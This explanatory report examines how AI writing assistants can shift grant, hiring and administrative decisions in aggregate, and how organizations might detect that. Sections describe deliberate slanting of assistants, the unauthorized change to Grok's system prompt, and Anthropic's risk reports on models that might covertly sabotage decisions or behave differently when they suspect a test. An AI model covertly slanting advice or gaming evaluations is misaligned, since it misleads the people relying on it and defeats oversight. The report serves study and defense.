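The result also depends somewhat on the detector. When Qian's team rebuilt it with text from Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link between AI use and distinctiveness was no longer significant. They point out that most scientists were using ChatGPT in 2023, before the Gemini and Claude models they tested were available. But a detector built with Claude gave broadly similar results to the original, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

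Word-based detectors may become less reliable as models change. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases typical of AI writing in the abstracts of 221,425 funded grants. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at the British funder UKRI. By 2026 it was well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but still rising at NIH. Scientists funded by NSF and UKRI may be using AI less, or newer models may use fewer of these words and phrases.

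### Clearer writing, safer projects or different applicants?

Clearer writing could help a proposal win, but it doesn't explain the fall in distinctiveness. When Qian's team had a model rewrite 2021 abstracts without changing their content, average distinctiveness stayed almost the same. Abstracts with more AI use were also harder to read on a standard scale, but the scale measures only word and sentence length, so the arguments may still have been easier to follow.

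Differences between applicants can't fully explain the results either, because the researchers compared each scientist with herself over time. But if a scientist started using AI in 2024 and had also collected better preliminary data by then, the comparison would attribute some of the data's effect to AI.

The NIH result depends heavily on whether each scientist is compared with herself. Without that comparison, the same increase in AI use was associated with a success rate only about 1.3 points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 3.7. Making it raised the estimate to 4 points, with an interval of about 2 to 6, possibly because scientists who use AI heavily would otherwise win less often. The interval may also be too narrow, because the analysis apparently counts a proposal once for each of its investigators, and the error estimates don't seem to allow for that.

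The findings best fit the explanation that AI-assisted proposals were for safer projects, which would resemble earlier awards more closely, appeal to cautious reviewers and yield more papers without more highly cited ones. But an assistant may have made the projects safer, or scientists may have used AI more for projects that were already safe, such as a follow-up to earlier work. Qian and colleagues describe their results as associations for this reason. Randomly giving some scientists an assistant before they choose a project would distinguish between the two possibilities.

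### What the two agencies reward

The different results at NIH and NSF suggest that the same change in proposals can matter more under one selection rule than another. Both agencies rely on human reviewers, Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*. He suggests that review norms at NIH may favor incremental projects that are easy to carry out, and that AI helps proposals fit those norms. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the difference remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, so the subjects each agency funds don't fully explain it. NIH's preference for strong preliminary results could also be a factor.

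The evidence that AI use affects proposal success differently at NIH and NSF is weak. The NSF estimate rests on about 800 proposals with a known result. For the same increase in AI use as at NIH, its 95% interval runs from about −3.4 to 4.3 points, which includes NIH's 4-point gain. A direct test of the difference between the agencies gives a p-value of about 0.11. The difference in publications is much clearer statistically, but NSF projects often produce software, data or training that a count of papers doesn't include.

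The proposals from 2021 and 2022 would allow a better test of the selection rules. Qian's explanation would be more convincing if NIH, but not NSF, favored proposals close to earlier awards before ChatGPT existed.

Even if AI helps individual scientists win grants, they can't keep that advantage once everyone uses it. If the number of grants is fixed, the cutoff for funding rises as proposals improve. But any shift toward conventional projects would remain.

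A rule about individual applications would do little to prevent this. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that since July 2025 NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, but has allowed limited assistance. Many proposals in Qian's AI-using group would probably comply, since AI sentences typically make up around 10% to 15% of each.

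### When anyone can write a tailored letter

Employers have long used cover letters to judge diligence as well as writing. A letter tailored to a job takes effort, and people who put effort into applying may also put it into the work. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. It stops being informative if everyone can produce one easily.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether AI-assisted applications have changed whom employers hire on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there can receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The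 platform introduced its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release.

The researchers had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how well each one responded to the job description. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. The researchers removed the tailoring points from any letter that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker. The platform also recorded how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job description.

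| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point | 1.7 points | 0.0 points |

In the later period, employers lost information because the differences between letters no longer predicted who would do good work, even though letters varied more than before. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote letters that scored higher, but among letters from the platform's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

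The price comparison understates the change, because one standard deviation covered more points in 2024. Each extra point of letter quality was worth about $9.20 before ChatGPT and $3.30 afterward. Applications per job also roughly doubled, from 29 to 63, so employers may have read letters less carefully. Less careful reading could explain why they paid less for good letters, but not why good letters stopped predicting five-star results.

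These estimates come directly from records of applications and hires, but they lack a comparison group of jobs that AI didn't affect. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to having one, because it compares workers on the same platform with and without access to its AI tool. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance that an employer would respond. The letters of weaker writers improved the most, so tailoring became a poorer guide for employers.

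### Who gets hired in the simulation

Galdin and Silbert's best-known result, that employers hire able workers less often, comes from a simulation. They couldn't observe ability, so they inferred it from each worker's price and time spent applying, assuming that more able workers find it easier to write a good letter. Using only data from before ChatGPT, they calculated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from the letters and everything else stayed the same.

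In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%. More able workers tend to charge more, so they are hired less often when employers choose mainly on price. Employers lose little, because lower wages make up for weaker hires. An organization with a fixed pay scale, such as the transport authority, wouldn't save on wages and could lose more.

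The real market had not gone that far by mid-2024, since employers were still willing to pay somewhat more for applicants with better letters. The share of jobs that workers completed fell by only about 1% after ChatGPT's release. That is weak evidence against a large drop in workers' ability, because AI may have made the coding easier.

Results from other job applications are mixed. *Labor market signals* (2026), forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. It attributes the lack of extra invitations to AI mostly improving standard passages that recruiters give little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. AI could make applications more informative if the most able applicants benefited most from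 it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about his research, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur or sharpen differences in skill, depending on the conditions.

### Falling back on track records

When employers can't rely on letters, they can turn to credentials and work history. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best hiring rule for society chooses almost the same people as a rule based on these visible qualifications alone. Such qualifications would be a poor substitute for letters on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Qualifications may be more informative in professions with demanding exams or licenses.

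A funder that relies more on track records and preliminary data would also favor subjects that already have them. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two possible studies. One looks at AI news systems in a language with few speakers, where researchers first have to build a dataset. The other looks at a popular English-language system that already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible every time it faced such a choice. The smaller language would then remain poorly studied because nobody had studied it before, even if the panel judged every application fairly.

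## What if someone slants the assistant on purpose?

Someone who slants an AI assistant on purpose can choose both the direction of the slant and the cases it affects. In the longest experiment so far, eight weeks of covert argument changed very few minds. But a slanted assistant can influence an organization without changing anyone's mind, as long as staff approve its drafts.

### Where a slant can come from

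The transport authority's assistant might favor one bus company for any of four reasons.

| Source of the slant | Does anyone intend it? | Which memos it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of training | No | Usually all memos of a similar kind | Until the developer changes the model |
| House position, such as an open rule to favor local firms | Yes, and staff know | Those the rule covers | Until the authority changes the rule |
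| Covert influence by a vendor, insider or attacker | Yes, but staff don't know | Possibly only those about one supplier | Until someone finds and removes it |
| A model pursuing aims of its own | No person does | Possibly only those that bear on its aims | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |

Intent affects which remedies work. Adding a point to every risk score can correct an accidental lean, but it may fail against someone who slants the assistant on purpose, because that person can respond to the correction. Staff can openly debate a house position and change it if it turns out to be a mistake.

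Suppose an insider makes the assistant lower the risk score of one of 200 suppliers by two points. The average over all suppliers falls by only 0.01, but the change could keep that supplier's renewal from going to the committee. The authority would have to look at suppliers separately to see it. An analyst who knows the supplier well would also have a better chance of noticing a two-point change than a change of a tenth of a point.

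The slant can also outlast its source. An administrator can reverse a bad instruction in minutes, but the memos that staff approved in the meantime stay on file.

Deliberate slants seem to persuade people more than accidental ones. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models clearly moved people toward a side when researchers told them to argue for it. When the models only gave information, their own political lean had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

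A vendor could slant an assistant purely for commercial reasons. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, warn about personalized, undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies. Many of their participants said the AI had affected their decisions. For the authority, the equivalent would be an assistant that recommends its vendor's business partners.

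### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest fears about covert influence come from experiments in which people agree to debate a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. If a vendor could secretly do this to everyone who used its assistant, it could change an organization's opinions within months.

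Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version of this fear. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

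Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size and the analysis ignored people's earlier answers. Using those answers would narrow the interval. Even the upper end, 0.12, is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

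Part of the larger effect would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the same share remained here, the open conversation would still have moved opinion by 8 or 9 points after a month.

These results weaken the idea that a chatbot can gradually talk its users into anything. Eight weeks of opportunities did not make up for the lack of a direct argument, which people can refuse. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

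An office assistant already has its user's attention, though. The policy came up only occasionally in people's chats, whereas every draft about a supplier is about the decision. The chatbot also had to argue against views people already held, while an analyst with a new supplier may have no view yet. Most importantly, the experiment measured attitudes, not documents. In Jakesch's experiment with slanted writing suggestions, people's posts shifted more than twice as much as their opinions.

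### When one point matters

A shift of one percentage point rarely changes any one decision. Suppose nine committee members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each becomes one point more likely to vote yes, the chance of a yes majority rises from 50% to about 52.5%. With a 21-point shift, that chance would rise to about 91%.

The same one-percentage-point shift matters more in large groups and long series of decisions. With 101 members instead of nine, it would raise the chance of a yes majority to about 58%. If it applied to all 10,000 taxi license applications the authority handles in a year, about 100 would have a different result. These examples assume the assistant pushes everyone the same way. In the eight-week experiment, it argued against whatever each person believed, so shifts among supporters and opponents of the policy would have partly canceled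 out in the overall vote.

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would also be hard to find, because the authority would need almost three years of its license reports to detect it reliably. But few people would go to the trouble of slanting an assistant to gain so little on each case. Someone who wanted to influence a particular contract would need a much larger effect on it.

### Slanted advice on a city budget

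People's decisions can shift much more when they ask a slanted assistant for advice on the decision itself. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining funds among four services. Each person proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot that gave feedback, and then made a final budget. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

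Participants changed their budgets most when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of their own. The table gives the average change from first to final budget, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
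| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, about 8 points of the budget moved between services that liberals tend to favor and services that conservatives tend to favor. Some people might have changed their budgets anyway, but 12 of the study's 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot were statistically significant.

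The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. For example, the conservative version talked more about security, and the liberal version talked more about fairness.

About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. The test was weak, because the groups were small and people who noticed the bias may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected on some measures, but other differences could explain that too.

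In a second task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal, and the liberal chatbot had no further effect. An organization that compares a suspect assistant with a supposedly neutral one could therefore miss a slant they share.

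Fisher's budget task resembles office work more than the eight-week experiment does, because people brought a decision to the assistant and 48% of them asked for its opinion. But the slant was strong and the researchers measured its effect immediately, as in the experiments with slanted writing assistants. The size of these shifts is therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary product would shift people's views.

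Instructions can reduce some kinds of deliberate slant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss conspiracy theories with AI models. Models told to promote a theory substantially increased belief in it, but a later correction reversed the effect. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely.

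An accuracy rule would be less effective against a memo that misleads only through omission or emphasis. It also works only if the person who controls the assistant's instructions wants to include it.

### The unauthorized change to Grok

In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. According to xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), the change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

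For a few hours that day, Grok brought up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. Users noticed because the replies were so far off topic. SpaceDaily reports that when one user asked about it, Grok replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI". A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong, so this reply was weaker evidence than the pattern across many replies.

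xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised stricter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and public system prompts. According to The Decoder (2025), it had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, so its controls had failed at least twice in about three months.

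The incident shows that one person with access can change an assistant's answers to everyone at once. We can learn less from it about how quickly anyone would find a subtler change. Grok's replies were public, so thousands of people could see that the same subject kept coming up. In an office, each draft may have only one or two readers, and a slanted remark about a supplier would not look out of place in a memo about that supplier.

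Publishing system prompts helps outsiders spot a slanted instruction, provided the company publishes the version it actually uses. Publishing prompts can't reveal a slant the model learned in training.

### How Anthropic rates the risk from its own models

A model could also influence decisions in pursuit of aims that nobody meant it to have. AI researchers call a model with such aims misaligned. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on its own model Claude Opus 4.6 described the threat that models used heavily by AI developers or governments might "manipulate decision-making" or insert security flaws into software. Anthropic's broader risk report that month had a section on "decision sabotage within major governments".

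Anthropic's rating of the risk has risen during the year. It called the overall risk for Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also relied on internal monitoring, security controls and tests for hidden aims. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

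In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so the increase is not evidence that models have started to slant advice.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It says a catastrophe is more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from use by customers, and it rates the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model as low. But it acknowledges that models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

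The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

The independent evaluator METR has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning better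 than its underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

The reports also go out of date quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to July 15, and he considers a month's delay long at the current pace of AI development.

These ratings all concern the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Even if that risk were zero, an assistant could slightly favor one bus company in routine memos. A customer who wants to know about that kind of slant, or about covert influence by the vendor, needs evidence from its own documents.

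## Can checking every output guarantee against an aggregate shift?

Checking every output can limit an aggregate shift but can't rule one out. A reviewer who judges each case before reading the draft can reduce a shift without noticing it, but this takes up much of the time the assistant would have saved.

### Acceptable one at a time

Some properties carry over from single documents to the whole set. If no memo discloses a client's name, the set doesn't either. Balance doesn't carry over, because it depends on how the memos are spread across the acceptable range.

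Suppose the transport authority considers 200 contract renewals a year, and a risk score of 4, 5 or 6 would be defensible for each. Analysts working alone give the three scores equally often, so about 67 contracts get a 6, which sends them to the committee. The assistant gives every contract a 4. The supervisor checks all 200 memos and rightly approves each one, because a careful colleague could have written it, but no contracts go to the committee.

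Someone can learn little from a single score of 4. But analysts working alone would score ten contracts in a row at 4 only about once in 59,000 tries, so someone who compared ten such memos would have good reason to be suspicious.

The supervisor's check guarantees that the average score is off by no more than the error she allows in each score. She allows 1 point, so the average could still lean by up to 1 point. To keep the average within 0.1 points this way, she would have to reject every memo that was more than 0.1 points off, and colleagues rarely agree that closely.

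A balanced set doesn't guarantee acceptable documents either. If half the memos are far too harsh and half are far too lenient, the average can be exactly right even though every memo is wrong. Auditing the totals therefore can't replace reviewing each output.

### When checking would be enough

If the harm is visible in the document, like a dangerous dose, a reviewer who catches every case protects the whole set. A lean in the draft's judgment is harder to guard against, because the reviewer needs her own view of the case to compare with the draft, and her corrections must not lean either.

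Suppose an assistant scores taxi license applicants 0.1 points higher on average than the reviewer would, and the gaps between their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. When the reviewer rejects a score, she replaces it with her own. The table shows how much of the 0.1-point shift remains under different ways of checking.

| How she checks | Drafts she changes | Shift that remains |
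|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0.10 |
| Scores the applicant first, then changes drafts more than 1 point away | 32% | 0.02 |
| Scores the applicant first, then changes drafts more than 2 points away | 5% | 0.07 |
| Reads the draft first, which pulls her score halfway toward it, then changes drafts more than 1 point away | 5% | 0.09 |
| Scores the applicant first, but changes only drafts more than 1 point too low | 14% | 0.30 |

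In the second row, she removes four-fifths of the shift without knowing it exists. Drafts more than a point too high are slightly more common than drafts more than a point too low, so she lowers scores more often than she raises them. This is a strength of per-output review, but she has to score every applicant herself and change almost a third of the drafts.

Most of the benefit disappears if she reads the draft first or has picked up the assistant's habits, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

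In the last row, the check triples the shift. She might correct only low scores if refused applicants appeal and approved ones never complain. Correcting only low scores would create a shift of 0.24 points even if the assistant had no lean.

### Will experts fix what matters?

A defender of per-output review could accept all this and still expect it to work, because the person who signs a memo has a reputation to protect and will correct the errors that matter. Smaller errors then have to get past a second reader, a committee or a fixed budget. If three stages each remove half of the shift that reaches them, only an eighth remains, and the 400 extra taxi licenses calculated earlier fall to about 50. The ICML trial, which found similar acceptance rates under strict and loose AI rules, is consistent with this defense, as are doctors' decisions to discard most AI-drafted replies.

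How much of the lean people at later stages can correct depends on what they know. A committee that hears from bus drivers can correct memos that are too favorable to a supplier, but one that reads only the same assistant's summaries will probably end up with the same lean. In the example with 200 contracts, the committee can't correct anything because the scores keep the contracts from reaching it.

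Accountability also works better for conspicuous errors. If a badly repaired bus crashes, someone will ask who approved the renewal, but nobody has to answer for 67 contracts that the committee never discussed, especially if most of the suppliers turn out fine. The defense may therefore hold in some organizations but not others, and each would have to check whether it does.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

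The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output and override it "in any particular situation". For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

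Most of these powers apply to one output at a time. The duty to watch for anomalies could include patterns across many outputs, and a separate chapter of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after putting them on the market. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to compare assisted work with unassisted work, which is how an organization would find a small, consistent bias.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings helped people who classified tissue samples but failed to protect people who wrote essays with a slanted assistant. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address causes in a system's design and the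 context where people use it. An employer, for example, decides how many drafts a reviewer must check in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border management to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI safety components in regulated products will follow on August 2, 2028. Systems already in service by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, though Mayer Brown finds it unclear how public authorities will be treated.

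Many ordinary drafting assistants will fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act lists the high-risk uses, and writing a memo about a bus repair contract doesn't appear to be one of them. Screening job applicants is listed, but *Article 6*, also published by the European Commission, exempts a system in a listed area if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, or prepares material for a person's assessment. These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people.

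In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. As Mayer Brown explains, a system that points a person to relevant data may count as preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation doesn't. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could be exempt, while one that chooses the qualifications would be high-risk. A general-purpose assistant can count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude the listed high-risk uses.

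Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes a passage from the draft under which a provider can't categorize a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

Even so, the exemptions may let aggregate effects through. The exemption for improving completed work seems to cover a tool that polishes a manager's assessment of a job applicant, but in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, edits of this kind sometimes changed what students had argued. The exemption for preparatory work might cover a tool that selects which parts of an applicant's file the manager sees. The exemptions in Article 6 rest on the premise that such systems don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system could meet that standard in each decision and still materially influence a year's decisions taken together.

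Human review can also remove a duty to disclose. Article 50 requires organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exception makes sense if the concern is that nobody is accountable for the text. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to identify AI-assisted documents, which they would need to do to check whether those documents lean in one direction.

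### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to new state bills.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some protected an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who checks each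 decision. The agency and its vendor can then avoid blame for the algorithm.

Some of Green's evidence concerns the two conditions in the taxi license example. Algorithmic advice can change how people weigh a decision without their noticing, so their view is no longer independent of the advice. Their corrections can also be biased. Judges in Kentucky, for example, were more likely to overrule a recommendation for lenient bail terms when the defendant was Black.

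Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which could no longer assume that a reviewer will catch problems.

Much of Green's evidence comes from algorithms that score people, such as defendants awaiting trial, so it applies less directly to assistants that write prose. A public review would be excessive for a tool that tidies meeting notes. But the demand for evidence would suit the transport authority. Before relying on supervisors to check memos, it could test them on memos with a known lean and see how much of the lean they remove.

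*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone looks at results across many cases, for example to monitor fairness between groups, and can have the system retrained or the work reorganized. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. By this account, an organization that only checks each output is missing the layer most likely to find an aggregate shift. The framework is a proposal, though, and the paper lists how to make oversight effective among the open problems.

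### What developers have promised

Developers can detect an aggregate shift more easily than their customers can, because they can study a model's output across many organizations. Two developers have published principles relevant to such shifts.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behavior the company wants from its model Claude. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls it the final authority and says all of Claude's other training should be consistent with it. The constitution lists scale and correlation as two ways Claude differs from a human professional. Claude talks with an enormous number of people, and every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers set during training), so the copies tend to make the same choices and their consistent mistakes add up.

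Because Claude could affect society much more than one person could by nudging people toward its own views, Anthropic wants it to help people reason well and to avoid encouraging them to depend too much on AI or converge on the same views. Claude may still share a view or call a claim false.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026, and "human agency" is now one of the document's five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction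 of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses scale more directly in its red lines, the limits on how anyone may use OpenAI's models. They prohibit using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged. They would apply to a vendor who secretly slanted an assistant, but an accidental slant in risk memos isn't manipulation in any ordinary sense.

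These principles describe what the companies want, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave. A well-meaning model also has much the same difficulty as the supervisor. When it writes one memo, it normally can't see the other 199, and a score of 4 may look as reasonable to it as to her.

An assistant that seeks balance in every conversation could push every memo toward the same cautious middle. A developer could detect this by comparing outputs across many users, and could then correct it by changing the model for everyone at once. However, a mistaken correction would also reach every customer.

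### Can institutions drift without any single failure?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue far more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, even if each replacement is sensible by itself.

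This can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone. Changes in one institution can also weaken the others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers might use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and citizens who pay little tax might have less influence over the government that writes those laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future.

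Critics reply that people would still own the AI systems, vote and make laws. If the systems did what their owners wanted, people could use them to notice the drift and resist it. If the systems didn't, the main problem would be misaligned AI, which researchers already worry about. Institutions have also adapted to earlier waves of automation, and voters tend to object when things go badly for them.

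Kulveit answered some of these replies in a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complains that people often move the difficulty from one institution to another. For example, they expect the state to protect people from the economy without explaining what would keep the state on people's side. An AI that faithfully serves each user also doesn't solve the problem if competition pushes users toward choices that harm them all. In a small example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each benefit from adopting the same algorithm, but they hire worse people when both adopt it.

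The studies of assisted drafts suggest that a body of documents can shift even when every document passes its check, but they offer only limited support for the larger claim. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions that no longer need people, and the transport authority still depends on its analysts, drivers and passengers. If the memos become too favorable to a bad supplier, buses will break down and passengers will complain, giving the authority feedback that may be slow but doesn't come from the assistant.

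## How can an organization detect and limit an aggregate shift?

An organization can detect an aggregate shift by having staff write a random share of documents without the assistant and comparing them with the rest. Limiting a shift is harder. Some remedies have worked in experiments, but most take extra time, and there is little evidence on how they perform in ordinary office work.

### Designing the audit

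The transport authority should write down what it will measure before anyone looks at the data. For supplier memos, it could measure how often they recommend renewal, their stance toward the supplier, the risk score, and whether they omit an option such as splitting the contract between two firms. If it tests four unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. It can avoid this by naming one main outcome, or by using a stricter level for each, which takes about 40% more documents.

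An audit of how AI assistants affect judgment should measure more than accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people without AI, but they needed less evidence to say the theme was there, so they made a different mix of mistakes, which an audit that only counted mistakes would have missed.

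The authority then randomly chooses which writers get the assistant, or which reports staff write with it. If the authority is already introducing the assistant gradually, it can randomize the order in which teams get access and compare those teams with the ones still waiting. This adds little work, but the comparison ends when the last team gets access, so staff should keep writing some reports without the assistant.

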